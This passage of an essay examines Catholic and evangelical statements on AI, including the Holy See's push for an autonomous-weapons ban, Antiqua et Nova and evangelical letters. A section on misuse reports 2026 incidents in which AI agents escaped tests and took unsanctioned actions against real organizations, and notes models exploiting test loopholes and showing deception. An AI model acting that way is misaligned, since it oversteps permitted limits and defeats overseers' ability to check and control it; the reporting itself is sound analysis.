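An obvious objection to a ban is that machines might err less than soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry. If soldiers wrongly killed civilians in 5 strikes out of 100 and machines in 2, a ban would mean three more such strikes in every hundred, and it would be hard to justify them to the victims' families by saying that a human being had made the decision.

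Balestrero, who represents the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, did not address this reply, but he repeated Francis's remark to the G7 that an ethical decision takes into account "the values at stake and the duties that derive from those values" as well as the outcome. On this view, a lower error rate doesn't settle the question, just as fairer software would not settle whether a defendant has a right to a human judge. The position is coherent, but it would mean more deaths if the machines really are better, and neither man said how many more would be too many.

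A critic could also say the judgement isn't missing, because a commander decided to launch the weapon and can stand trial for it. I think that depends on what the commander knew.

Someone who fires a missile at a radar station has already judged that target, but when someone sends out a drone to hunt for fighters over three days, nobody judges whether the particular man it finds should die. Landmines have the same fault, since they kill whoever steps on them. The Holy See Mission to the UN (2025) also compares such weapons to landmines and objects to both.

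Readers who do not share Francis's view of moral judgement may find arguments about consequences more persuasive. He observed in the Peace Day message that remote control already makes people less aware of the devastation they cause and of their responsibility for it. If machines also make wars easier to fight, fewer mistakes per strike could still mean more deaths. For example, 1,000 strikes with a 5% error rate would wrongly kill civilians in 50 cases, while 4,000 strikes with a 2% error rate would do so in 80.

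The Holy See added another such argument in a position paper of November 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it warned that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and set off "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". Two armies of drones could start a war that nobody had chosen, even if every drone were more accurate than any soldier. This warning about loss of control, possibly on a catastrophic scale, is much more specific than anything in Francis's three texts. It is also a prediction, so evidence about how such systems behave could strengthen or weaken it.

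The argument leaves open how much human control is enough. Francis wanted oversight to be "adequate, meaningful and consistent". Balestrero welcomed the terms "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in a draft text but asked for more clarity. He was right to ask, because an officer who approves a machine's suggested target every twenty seconds has only nominal control.

### A treaty on AI and a treaty on weapons

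In the Peace Day message, Francis urged the world's governments to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI "in its many forms", which would cover hiring software as well as drones. This request is separate from the Holy See's request for a treaty on weapons. Francis reasoned that AI operates globally, so national laws need international agreements alongside them. He wanted the rules to encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones, and he wanted the poor and powerless to have a say in them.

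Francis did not specify which uses the treaty should forbid, who would carry out inspections, or what would happen to a state that broke it. Because he wanted it to cover the development of AI as well as its use, the treaty could in principle limit how powerful a system anyone may build, but he did not propose such a limit. He also did not repeat his request for a treaty at the G7, where he addressed some of the governments best placed to start negotiations.

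The Holy See's diplomats suggested an international organization for AI in 2021 and revived the idea in the November 2026 paper, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The Holy See has pressed for a ban throughout. In *Vatican official*, Glatz quoted an earlier envoy, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovic, who wanted governments to prohibit "killer robots" before they became a reality. In August 2024, Balestrero complained that battlefields had become testing grounds for ever more sophisticated weapons.

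The Holy See therefore also wants a moratorium while governments negotiate. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, its foreign minister, proposed this to world leaders at the UN in September 2023, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a binding prohibition by 2026, and the Holy See Mission backed that date in May 2025.

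### The talks in 2026

In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the armed forces a memo on AI, and the United States was moving fast on a policy that included autonomous weapons. In February the Holy See told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the weaponization of AI had helped bring humanity to "a critical juncture", according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

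Pressure for a treaty grew later in the year. In August, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reported their appeal and one from Leo XIV, who had already set out his own rules for AI in war in *Magnifica Humanitas*. On 3 September, a group of government experts adopted its final report, which gave the convention's review conference in November a basis for its work.

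At that conference the Holy See asked for an immediate moratorium and a binding treaty. The treaty would prohibit systems that target people or can be expected to kill or injure them by accident, and regulate the rest. InfoVaticana notes that the Holy See's paper does not dispute the right to armed defence. According to the paper, the judgements that the laws of war require are a matter of "unique and irreplaceable" human virtues.

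The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States and Russia among the opponents. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for binding rules, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

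Instead, the experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its disappointment seems justified, since the compromise missed the 2026 target and leaves armies free to develop and use these weapons during the drafting.

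The willing states could negotiate a treaty among themselves, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s. But the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and in October 2025 the Holy See Mission expressed grave concern that some member states were leaving it.

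## Antiqua et Nova, the Vatican's 2025 doctrinal note

In the same month as his message to Davos, Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova*, a much longer text on AI, and ordered its publication. It is a doctrinal note, so it carries less authority than an encyclical. The Vatican departments for Culture and Education and for the Doctrine of the Faith published it on 28 January 2025, two weeks after the pope approved it. Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça signed it with their secretaries, Armando Matteo and Paul Tighe. Tighe is the bishop who attended the first of the Minerva Dialogues with technology executives.

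*Antiqua et Nova* is addressed mainly to "those entrusted with transmitting the faith", including parents, teachers, pastors and bishops (paragraph 5). The Vatican departments that issued it also hope to reach anyone who thinks technology should serve people and the common good. Because the note is written for teachers of the faith, it frequently quotes saints and councils, and many of its 117 paragraphs are about human beings rather than machines.

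*AI and the Vatican* points out that this note has a different purpose from most doctrinal notes of recent decades, which corrected errors or defended disputed teachings. Catholic World Report's *AI, the Technocratic Paradigm, and Integral Human Fulfillment* describes the pope's approval as "general", which means the text remains the work of the two departments, but adds that the concerns are unmistakably those of Francis. The footnotes support this, citing his Peace Day message alone more than a dozen times.

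### Two meanings of intelligence

*Antiqua et Nova* starts from a definition of AI by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who organized the 1956 workshop that launched AI research. McCarthy described the goal as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. In paragraph 10, the note objects that people now use "intelligence" as if it meant the same thing in humans and machines. It argues that intelligence in humans is a faculty of the whole person, while in machines it means performing tasks.

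Antiqua et Nova gives the example of the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. It objects in paragraph 11 that such a test checks only whether the machine gives appropriate responses, not how it arrives at them. It concludes in paragraph 12 that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think". Footnote 12 softens this a little by allowing people to speak of machines thinking if they mean calculation, but it describes human thought as a creative process that "eludes programming".

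Suppose a widow writes to her sister about her husband's funeral, and a program and a human translator turn the letter into equally good English. By McCarthy's standard, they did the same thing. Antiqua et Nova would hold that the translator understood the letter, as someone with a body who has loved people and perhaps buried one of them, while the program only produced the right words.

Antiqua et Nova gives the reasons in paragraphs 30 to 35. It holds that human intelligence grows through a lifetime of bodily experience, a fundamentally different process from that of AI, which has no body and learns from recorded data. People can learn from an illness, a sunset or an embrace after a quarrel, and "no device, working solely with data" can match that, according to the note. Writing in Commonweal, Georgetown political scientist Thomas Banchoff divided the argument into three parts: human intelligence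 includes loving and choosing as well as calculating, it belongs to a body, and it develops in relationships.

The argument about machine intelligence in Antiqua et Nova contains two claims. The first is about what intelligence is, and no achievement by a machine could refute it. Antiqua et Nova says in footnote 10 that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would be intelligent only in the functional sense. The second claim is about what machines can do. Paragraph 31 refers to "inherent limitations", and paragraph 32 says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. The word "currently" suggests less certainty about the future than the rest of the argument implies.

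The second claim has held up less well. Paragraphs 8 and 9 describe existing AI as "narrow", with each application designed for a specific task, and they count answering questions as one such task. This was already out of date. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published the same week by an international group of experts, is entirely about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can converse on a wide range of topics, write programs and make short videos. A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading systems passed professional exams in law and medicine and answered PhD-level science questions as well as specialists did.

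*Antiqua et Nova* acknowledges in paragraph 3 that AI often rivals or surpasses humans in speed and skill. Its denial that machines think is therefore not a claim that their abilities are limited, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

### What the distinction protects

Antiqua et Nova warns in paragraph 34 that defining intelligence as just the performance of tasks may lead people to value each other by the tasks they can perform. An unborn child, an unconscious patient or a suffering old person would then count for little. The note holds that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and "remains intact in all circumstances".

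This argument for human dignity doesn't depend on the claim that machines cannot think. Even if someone built a machine that could, an unconscious patient would have the same worth as before. A reader who finds the note's philosophy of mind unconvincing can therefore still accept its ethics.

Banchoff also defends the note's philosophy. He considers the belief that consciousness comes solely from the physical operations of the brain to be an article of faith, no better supported than the Christian view. But he accepts that the gap between humans and machines may close if scientists someday explain consciousness and free will in material terms and reproduce them. He also thinks *Antiqua et Nova* does not fully address how well machines can imitate people. Its claim in paragraph 61 that no AI can genuinely experience empathy seems true to him now but may not stay true. He adds that because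 people tend to see human qualities in things, lifelike robots may become companions and, in some cases, trusted friends.

Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, raised a different objection in a May 2025 commentary on the Vatican note. He praised its account of human beings but doubted that anyone can separate our bodies and relationships from technology, because people have only ever approached the truth with the help of tools. An astronomer's knowledge of distant galaxies, for example, depends on a telescope. He also argued that if relationships shape who we are, as Antiqua et Nova says, relationships with machines probably do too. Filipović wanted the note to address which of these relationships are good for us and how engineers should design them.

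For Catholic readers, the note's main message became the distinction between performing tasks and thinking. In *AI*, an editorial for the Vatican newspaper, Tornielli (2025) wrote that AI "performs tasks, but it does not think". He discussed autonomous weapons but not AGI or the possibility of human extinction. National Catholic Register's *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After ‘Antiqua et Nova’* (2026) again led with the distinction between technological power and human intelligence.

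### Superintelligence and the companies

Antiqua et Nova reports in paragraph 9 that some people expect AGI to become a superintelligence or to help humans live far longer. Some people are afraid that AI of this kind, though still hypothetical, might eventually "eclipse the human person", and others would welcome that. The note does not say here who is right about the technology.

Footnote 9 identifies two camps in this debate. Transhumanists want technology to take people beyond their present bodily and mental limits. Posthumanists expect it to change people so much that they would no longer be truly human. *Antiqua et Nova* rejects both views because they treat the body as an obstacle. This suggests that "eclipse" refers mostly to people ceasing to be human, and less to extinction. The division is also odd because it leaves out people who may have no opinion about the body, such as a computer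 scientist who fears that nobody could switch off a superintelligence.

*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 45 that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans assigned to them, but that as models become better at learning independently, people's ability to control them "may effectively diminish". It asks how to ensure that such systems work for people and not against them. Paragraph 44 requires that human decision-makers keep ultimate responsibility and that someone be accountable at each stage. These requirements make it easier to know whom to blame when a system does harm, but they won't help anyone stop the system.

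Antiqua et Nova expresses concern about ownership of AI by "a few powerful companies", warning in paragraph 53 that they could use it for their own gain or to steer public opinion. Its general remedy is subsidiarity, a principle of Catholic social doctrine that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do well. Families, companies, governments and international organizations would each act at their own level.

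Filipović found this too vague. He asked what anyone could do about the concentration of power, and how AI could become a public good. He also regretted that *Antiqua et Nova* does not discuss global regulation, even in its section on war. It does repeat Francis's call to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons, and it says regulators should hold companies accountable. But it leaves out the binding treaty on AI that Francis had requested in the Peace Day message, which is surprising given how often it cites that message.

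The International Theological Commission, which advises the doctrine department, has since built on this part of the note. Its *Quo vadis, humanitas?* repeatedly cites *Antiqua et Nova* when discussing the social risks of AI, according to Catholic Outlook's *Almost a Blasphemy*. Catholic Outlook sees concentrated power as a concern the two texts share.

### From autonomous weapons to human extinction

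*Antiqua et Nova* discusses war in paragraphs 98 to 103, under the heading "AI and Warfare". It argues in paragraph 99 that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which undermines the rule that war must be a last resort. It warns that such weapons could multiply beyond human oversight and start an arms race with "catastrophic consequences for human rights". Paragraph 100 repeats Francis's argument that only humans can make the moral judgements that killing requires.

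The reasoning in paragraph 101 goes like this:

1. Machines can already kill with precision and without a human operator.
2. It is "a small step" from such machines to ones capable of destruction on a large scale.
3. For this reason, some AI researchers fear an "existential risk", because the technology could act in ways that threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself".
4. This danger "demands serious attention".

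Antiqua et Nova is more explicit here than any of the three messages by Francis. It says that the technology itself might "act", which goes beyond a warning about bad people with powerful tools. Its definition of existential risk is looser than the usual one because it includes the destruction of a whole region, a catastrophe that humanity would survive.

The second step is most convincing as a point about how many people an attack requires. Flying 10,000 remotely piloted drones at once takes thousands of operators, some of whom may refuse to fire on a crowd. If the drones were autonomous, a single commander could order a massacre, which is a serious danger, though one that comes from the commander.

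Researchers who worry about losing control of AI are usually not thinking of military use, the reason *Antiqua et Nova* gives for their concern. The *International AI Safety Report* treats loss of control as a malfunction, and the abilities it considers relevant are using computers autonomously, programming, breaking into digital systems and evading human oversight. A software company could build a system with all of these abilities for purely civilian use.

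Antiqua et Nova discusses extinction in its section on war, and the remedy it proposes comes from the same section. Paragraph 103 calls for a stand against all uses of technology that "inherently threaten human life and dignity", and for the strictest ethical scrutiny of AI in weapons. An office assistant that can write code and run errands online would pass this test, because it doesn't inherently threaten anyone's life. The note discusses superintelligence in paragraph 9, the weakening of human control in paragraph 45 and extinction in paragraph 101, but it never connects the three.

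Their footnotes help to explain why.

| Footnote | Passage in the note | Text cited |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Hopes and fears about AGI and superintelligence (paragraph 9) | *Dignitas Infinita*, the doctrine department's 2024 declaration on human dignity |
| 184 | An arms race with catastrophic consequences (paragraph 99) | *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 text on the Church in the modern world |
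| 189 | Misuse as the more pressing concern (paragraph 102) | Francis's Peace Day message, on weapons in the wrong hands |
| 192 | Humanity "spiraling into self-destruction" (paragraph 103) | *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict XVI's 2009 encyclical |

All four cited sources are church texts. *Antiqua et Nova* puts "existential risk" in quotation marks and attributes the concern to "some AI researchers", but it names none of them and cites none of their work, so readers who want to know why these researchers are worried will have to look elsewhere. Other parts of the note do cite secular sources, including McCarthy, Turing, a UNESCO guide to AI in schools and a report by the UN's advisory body on AI.

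In paragraph 101, *Antiqua et Nova* again quotes *Gaudium et Spes*, along with a passage by Francis on the uncontrollable destructive power of modern war. The Council was writing with nuclear weapons in mind. The Church had thought for sixty years about weapons that could destroy humanity, so it was natural to treat AI as another one. But teaching about nuclear bombs is of limited help with a system that might make plans, which bombs don't do.

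### Is misuse the more pressing danger?

Immediately after its passage on extinction, *Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 102 that AI's "theoretical risks" deserve attention, but that "the more immediate and pressing concern" is how malicious individuals might misuse it. The note argues that although AI's future capabilities are unpredictable, past human atrocities are reason enough to expect abuse.

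This is sensible but limited. Humans have a long record of cruelty that machines lack, but machines capable of escaping control did not exist for most of that history, so the comparison is not very reassuring. *Antiqua et Nova* also refers to "individuals", although governments and armies committed most of the worst atrocities.

The evidence available in January 2025 supported the ranking fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report* classed scams, fake sexual images and child abuse material among the "well established" harms. It called loss of control "hypothetical" and found broad consensus that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause it. Experts disagreed widely about how likely it was in the following years, with some considering it implausible and others likely.

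The comparison is closer for catastrophic harm, because misuse on the scale of paragraph 101 was also partly theoretical in January 2025. Nobody had killed large numbers of people with the help of a chatbot. The same experts reported that a general-purpose system sometimes did better than specialists with internet access at planning how to produce a biological weapon, and that one company had raised its estimate of this risk from low to medium. But they added that a real attack would still take substantial resources and expertise.

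By early 2026 there was more evidence of misuse. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and groups associated with governments were using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

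Bengio and colleagues still judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though these were improving. They also noticed that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability might go undetected before release.

Several incidents followed in the summer of 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported on 31 July that the models had acted on their own. OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July. It ran a cybersecurity test on agents 122 times, and in 10 of the runs (about 8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

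There are good reasons not to exaggerate this incident. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the models' safety filters were off, and quoted the institute's technical paper, which reported that the attempts failed and that the institute knew of no real harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The incident also doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control.

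According to the paper that Willison quoted, the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and AISI, whose job is to watch AI systems for dangerous behaviour, noticed it only on the last day. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker treated the incident as part of a growing problem of control.

The incidents fit paragraph 45 rather well, because the agents used means that humans had not approved to pursue a goal those humans had given them. They do not fit either side of the ranking in paragraph 102. They were not misuse, since no malicious individual told the agents to attack these people, and they were not theoretical, since they happened.

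*Antiqua et Nova* was right to call misuse the more immediate concern, and still is, because misuse has done far more damage than runaway agents. But that does not make misuse more "pressing", because urgency also depends on how long safeguards take to develop. If a danger is eight years away and the safeguards take ten years, work on them should have started two years ago. The *International AI Safety Report* warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible". Yet paragraph 110 of the note recommends, as Francis did in his Davos message, responding as the effects of AI "become clearer", even though the danger in paragraph 101 could leave nobody to respond.

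### AI as an idol

In paragraphs 104 to 107, the Vatican departments take up their last specific question, our relationship with God. They observe that humanity is in some cases "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines, and that some scientists and futurists expect unimaginable advances from AGI. They worry that as people lose touch with God, some turn to AI for meaning or fulfilment.

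Antiqua et Nova says that putting AI, a human creation, in God's place is idolatry. Psalm 115 mocks idols that have mouths but do not speak. The note says AI may be more seductive than those idols because it can speak, "or at least gives the illusion of doing so". But people made AI, trained it on human writing and keep it running with their labour. The note also quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says that a craftsman is better than the idols he worships because he has life and they never had it. It concludes that someone who worships AI is really worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work".

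It is not obvious what counts as worshipping AI, but *Antiqua et Nova* describes an idolater as someone who turns to it as an "Other" greater than humanity, with which to share existence and responsibilities. A driver who follows a satnav into a traffic jam has trusted a machine too much but has hardly worshipped it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage, and obeys because they believe it must know better than any human, comes much closer. So does a government that lets a program set its policy because it believes no minister could be as wise.

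Antiqua et Nova describes people who willingly give up control out of admiration, before any machine has tried to take it. Even readers who do not believe in God can learn from this description, because such slow displacement could leave people unable to manage without the machine even if it never disobeyed anyone. Nicholas Sawicki, in a Catholic commentary on the note, also valued it for making readers consider how AI affects their relationships with one another and with God.

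But the comparison with the idols in the Psalm has a serious weakness. The prophets could ridicule idols because a statue can do nothing, and all the damage comes from the people who bow to it. *Antiqua et Nova* notes that AI, unlike a statue, seems to speak, but it misses the more important difference, which is that AI can act. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers does harm whether or not anyone worships it. The argument from the Book of Wisdom has a similar gap, because a living craftsman may well be better than the lifeless thing he has made and still be killed by it.

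### Responses from people who worry about extinction

Writers on AI safety paid more attention to *Antiqua et Nova* after Leo XIV published his encyclical in 2026. *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, criticized the encyclical and cited the 2025 note as proof that the Vatican "has done better before", because the note had discussed AGI and catastrophic risk. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom made a similar complaint about the encyclical and added that much of the recent literature on AI ethics also ignores the risk from a misaligned superintelligence. Paragraph 101 of the note is unusual by that standard. Transformer's praise is a little generous, though, because the note discusses AGI and catastrophe separately.

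*AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an earlier response from Future of Being Human, a research initiative at Arizona State University, compared the note with the safety report of the same week. It suggested that the scientists had described external threats and the Vatican internal ones, such as the erosion of truth and the dehumanization of decisions, and that each kind makes the other worse. The last point is a good one, because a public that no longer believes any video will struggle to agree on what to do about a real emergency. But the division between external and internal threats is too neat, because *Antiqua et Nova* also warns about extinction. *AI at a Crossroads* also suggested that both texts recognize that AI "is not simply a tool", but *Antiqua et Nova* states in paragraph 59 that people must understand it as "a tool, not a person".

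Paolo Benanti, the priest behind algorethics, has gone further than the note. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he calls building uncontrollable systems "morally unacceptable". He would not permit the development of superintelligence without sufficient oversight, a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and clear public consent. He also wants binding international treaties with independent enforcement. The Vatican departments had judged AI mainly by its uses, but Benanti would stop some systems before anyone used them. He advises the Vatican on AI, but this was an opinion article and doesn't commit anyone else.

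Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* summarizes Benanti's view as a demand that we "must not proceed" with superintelligence, which leaves out his conditions. According to the article, the Vatican has been more reserved because superintelligence is a contested concept and officials do not want to make statements that later developments contradict. That caution is understandable, since the Church still quotes its documents centuries later. But Benanti's conditions do not depend on a forecast. A company that could not show its system to be safe would have to wait, however far away superintelligence was.

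## Evangelical statements in the United States

The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington on 11 April 2019, ten months before the Rome Call. The ERLC is the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. The signers included nearly 70 Southern Baptist and other evangelical leaders, according to *ERLC’s AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019).

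### The 2019 Statement of Principles

The statement has a preamble and twelve articles. Each article has one paragraph that begins "We affirm", another that begins "We deny", and a list of Bible passages. Evangelicals had used this form before, most famously in the 1978 Chicago Statement on Biblical Inerrancy. The ERLC also included the full text as an appendix to *The Work of Our Hands*, its 2025 guide for churches.

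The denials make it harder for people to sign an article while interpreting it differently. In the article on work, the signers affirm that work is part of God's plan and that AI can help people with it. Someone who looks forward to a world without jobs might agree with that. But the signers also deny that humanity should use AI to move toward "lives of pure leisure", even if society becomes rich enough to allow it.

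In Article 1, the signers affirm that God created each human being in his image, with equal worth, dignity and moral agency. They deny that anyone should treat technology as having human worth, or use it to "usurp or subvert" the dominion over creation that God entrusted to humanity. An evangelical contributor to TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026) explains that this belief has political force because kings in the ancient Near East claimed to be the image of God to justify their power, and Genesis extended that royal dignity to everyone, including slaves.

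The denial in Article 1 is about how people use technology, so it doesn't cover an AI system that takes over a power grid against its makers' wishes, even though humans would lose some of their dominion. Article 3 has a similar gap. The signers deny that AI can ever be a moral agent and say that God will judge only humans, for their own actions and for those of their tools. A bank that unfairly refuses a loan therefore can't blame its software, but a machine could still break into a computer network without being a moral agent.

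The signers permit much in war that the Holy See wants to forbid. Article 10 accepts that AI may reduce deaths and better protect non-combatants. It requires "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables. If review after a strike meets this requirement, a weapon may choose its own targets without an officer approving each strike in advance. Pope Francis held that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

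The signers are as strict as Francis about responsibility. They hold that people bear all of it and cannot delegate any to AI, but they don't specify which people. If a drone mistook a wedding for a militia camp, the commander who launched it and the engineers who trained it could blame each other. The statement's clearest reference to mass killing concerns misuse. Article 10 denies every nation and group the right to use AI for genocide or terrorism.

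In Article 11, the signers say the public should help make AI policy because neither developers nor governments should set the norms alone. They also say that governing authority should never be delegated to AI, "even in a highly advanced state". This principle would bar a parliament from handing its powers to an AI, but it does not cover an AI that seizes those powers.

Article 12, on the future of AI, makes the boldest claims about the technology. The signers expected AI "that will far surpass many human abilities". This prediction has proved more accurate than the Vatican's description of AI as "narrow" six years later. The signers deny that AI will ever equal the worth of human beings. They also say they do not fear the future, because they know that nothing people create can "thwart his redemptive plan for creation" or "supplant humanity as his image bearers". It is less clear whether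 they meant that AI cannot exterminate humanity, which depends on what they believe God has promised.

Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) called the statement a landmark. Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical and AI scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, welcomed religious leaders' interest but called the document "disappointing" in a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in WashU's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019). He described real AI as "mindless and usually disembodied", unlike the androids of science fiction.

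### The 2023 Southern Baptist resolution

In June 2023, delegates from Southern Baptist churches, called messengers, adopted a resolution on AI at the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting in New Orleans. An ERLC spokesperson told The Baptist Paper (*SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI*, 2023) that no national denomination had done this before. Richard Land, who led the ERLC from 1988 to 2013, wrote in The Christian Post (*So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI*, 2023) that the messengers approved it overwhelmingly and that such resolutions, though not binding, are a serious sign of what Southern Baptists agree on.

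The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* makes requests of several groups:

- Southern Baptists themselves should help to shape AI now, before it has changed their churches and communities.
- Civic, industry and government leaders should develop, regulate and use AI "with the utmost care and discernment".
- Anyone who uses AI should do so honestly, and should not deceive others for unjust gain or "the accumulation of power".
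- Those who write principles or regulations should put human dignity at the centre.

These requests are so general that a senator could vote for or against almost any AI bill and claim to have shown care and discernment. *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence* (Alford, 2023) reports that the resolution was also meant to guide the denomination's lobbyists, who were therefore free to decide most of the details.

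The messengers were more precise about human dignity. They rejected the assumption that being human depends on having certain capacities, and based human worth on a God-given status. The Vatican's later *Antiqua et Nova* calls intelligence an essential aspect of the image of God and then has to explain why a clever machine does not share it. The Southern Baptists don't need that explanation, because on their view an infant would be worth infinitely more than even a machine that surpassed people at everything.

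The resolution mentions "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" but does not describe any. It does not mention weapons or losing control of AI, although the heads of leading AI companies had publicly warned of extinction two weeks earlier. The messengers ended by confessing that no technology can usurp God's power and that God will bring the world to its end "in His own time and in His own way", a line from their denomination's statement of faith.

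### The 2025 letter to President Trump

Loss of control over AI became an explicit concern on 21 May 2025, when two pastors, Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore, published an open letter to Donald Trump. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, spoke at Trump's first inauguration, and that Moore, the founder of a public relations firm, served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign.

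In the letter *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), hosted by the Future of Life Institute, pastors support powerful AI tools for medicine and other practical uses but oppose building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, promotes much the same distinction between tools and uncontrollable machines, so the pastors may have borrowed it.

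They asked Trump to convene an advisory council, or assign an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Its members would include people of faith and ethicists without a mainly commercial motive. They also hoped the government was doing everything necessary to stop "nefarious actors" from using AI to harm Americans.

The letter's signers nevertheless wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" and the United States to win the race. "There is no alternative," they wrote. "We must win." If an American company had built a system that it could not reliably control, and thought that a Chinese rival would have one in three months, the letter would give it reasons both to stop and to hurry.

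The signers could reply that the race is for useful tools, and that building a machine nobody can control does not win it. This is a good answer, but someone would have to decide when a tool has become such a machine, and the letter proposes no test. An advisory council could warn a company but not stop it. The wording would also allow a superintelligence if its makers knew how to control it.

Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill* counted 18 signers at the start, and the list has since grown to 32. It includes Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination, but also a retired Church of England vicar and a man who identifies himself only as "Christian and father". The organizers left the form open to other leaders, so the total is a poor measure of evangelical support. None of the 32 lists an office in the Southern Baptist Convention.

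### What changed between 2019 and 2025

| | 2019 statement | 2023 resolution | 2025 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Churches | Southern Baptists, leaders in government and industry, and users of AI | President Trump |
| Human dignity | Comes from the image of God | Comes from the image of God, not from what people do or contribute | Not mentioned |
| Who should control AI | Humans, with a say for the public | Leaders who show care and discernment | The United States, with an advisory council |
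| Dangers to humanity | Misuse in war, including genocide | "Dangerous" outcomes, with no examples | Machines that nobody can control, and misuse |

AI changed a great deal between the 2019 statement and the 2025 letter to Trump. The statement's last article treated AI that surpassed people as a future prospect. By 2025, companies were openly trying to build AGI, and the letter quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility that AI ends the world. The evangelicals who wrote the letter could find this worrying without changing their theology.

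The purpose had also changed. The ERLC wanted to equip churches to think about AI, so its statement explained what human beings are. Moore and Rodriguez wanted a decision from one politician. They left out the image of God and used arguments a secular reader could accept. This made their demand clear but left them without an explanation of why people should matter more than the machines that may surpass them.

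Different people wrote these texts, so they don't show that evangelicals as a whole had changed their minds. *The Work of Our Hands* came out a few months after the letter and kept to the ERLC's approach of 2019. Its practical cases include a pastor who preaches AI-drafted sermons and a lonely teenager who has become attached to a chatbot. The researchers advise the teenager's parents to share access to his devices and seek professional help if he needs it. They also expected much of the "hype" about AI to level off, which has not happened so far.

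### Letters, resolutions and a quarrel with Trump

Evangelicals petitioned Congress in the autumn of 2025. According to *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, 43 faith leaders asked lawmakers in November not to use that year's defence bill to override state laws on AI. Congress had passed no general AI law, so overriding state laws would have left developers with few rules. Another coalition, including the National Association of Evangelicals, urged the House of Representatives to restrict chatbots. Some evangelicals had also signed an October appeal to prohibit superintelligence.

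Trump's secular allies soon asked for more than Moore and Rodriguez had. In May 2026, more than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This would let the government refuse a model, which an advisory council cannot do. In June, Southern Baptist leaders addressed a different subject in a statement led by Lifeway Christian Resources, the denomination's publisher. *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings* (Waggoner, 2026) describes the statement as guidance for pastors on using AI in ministry.

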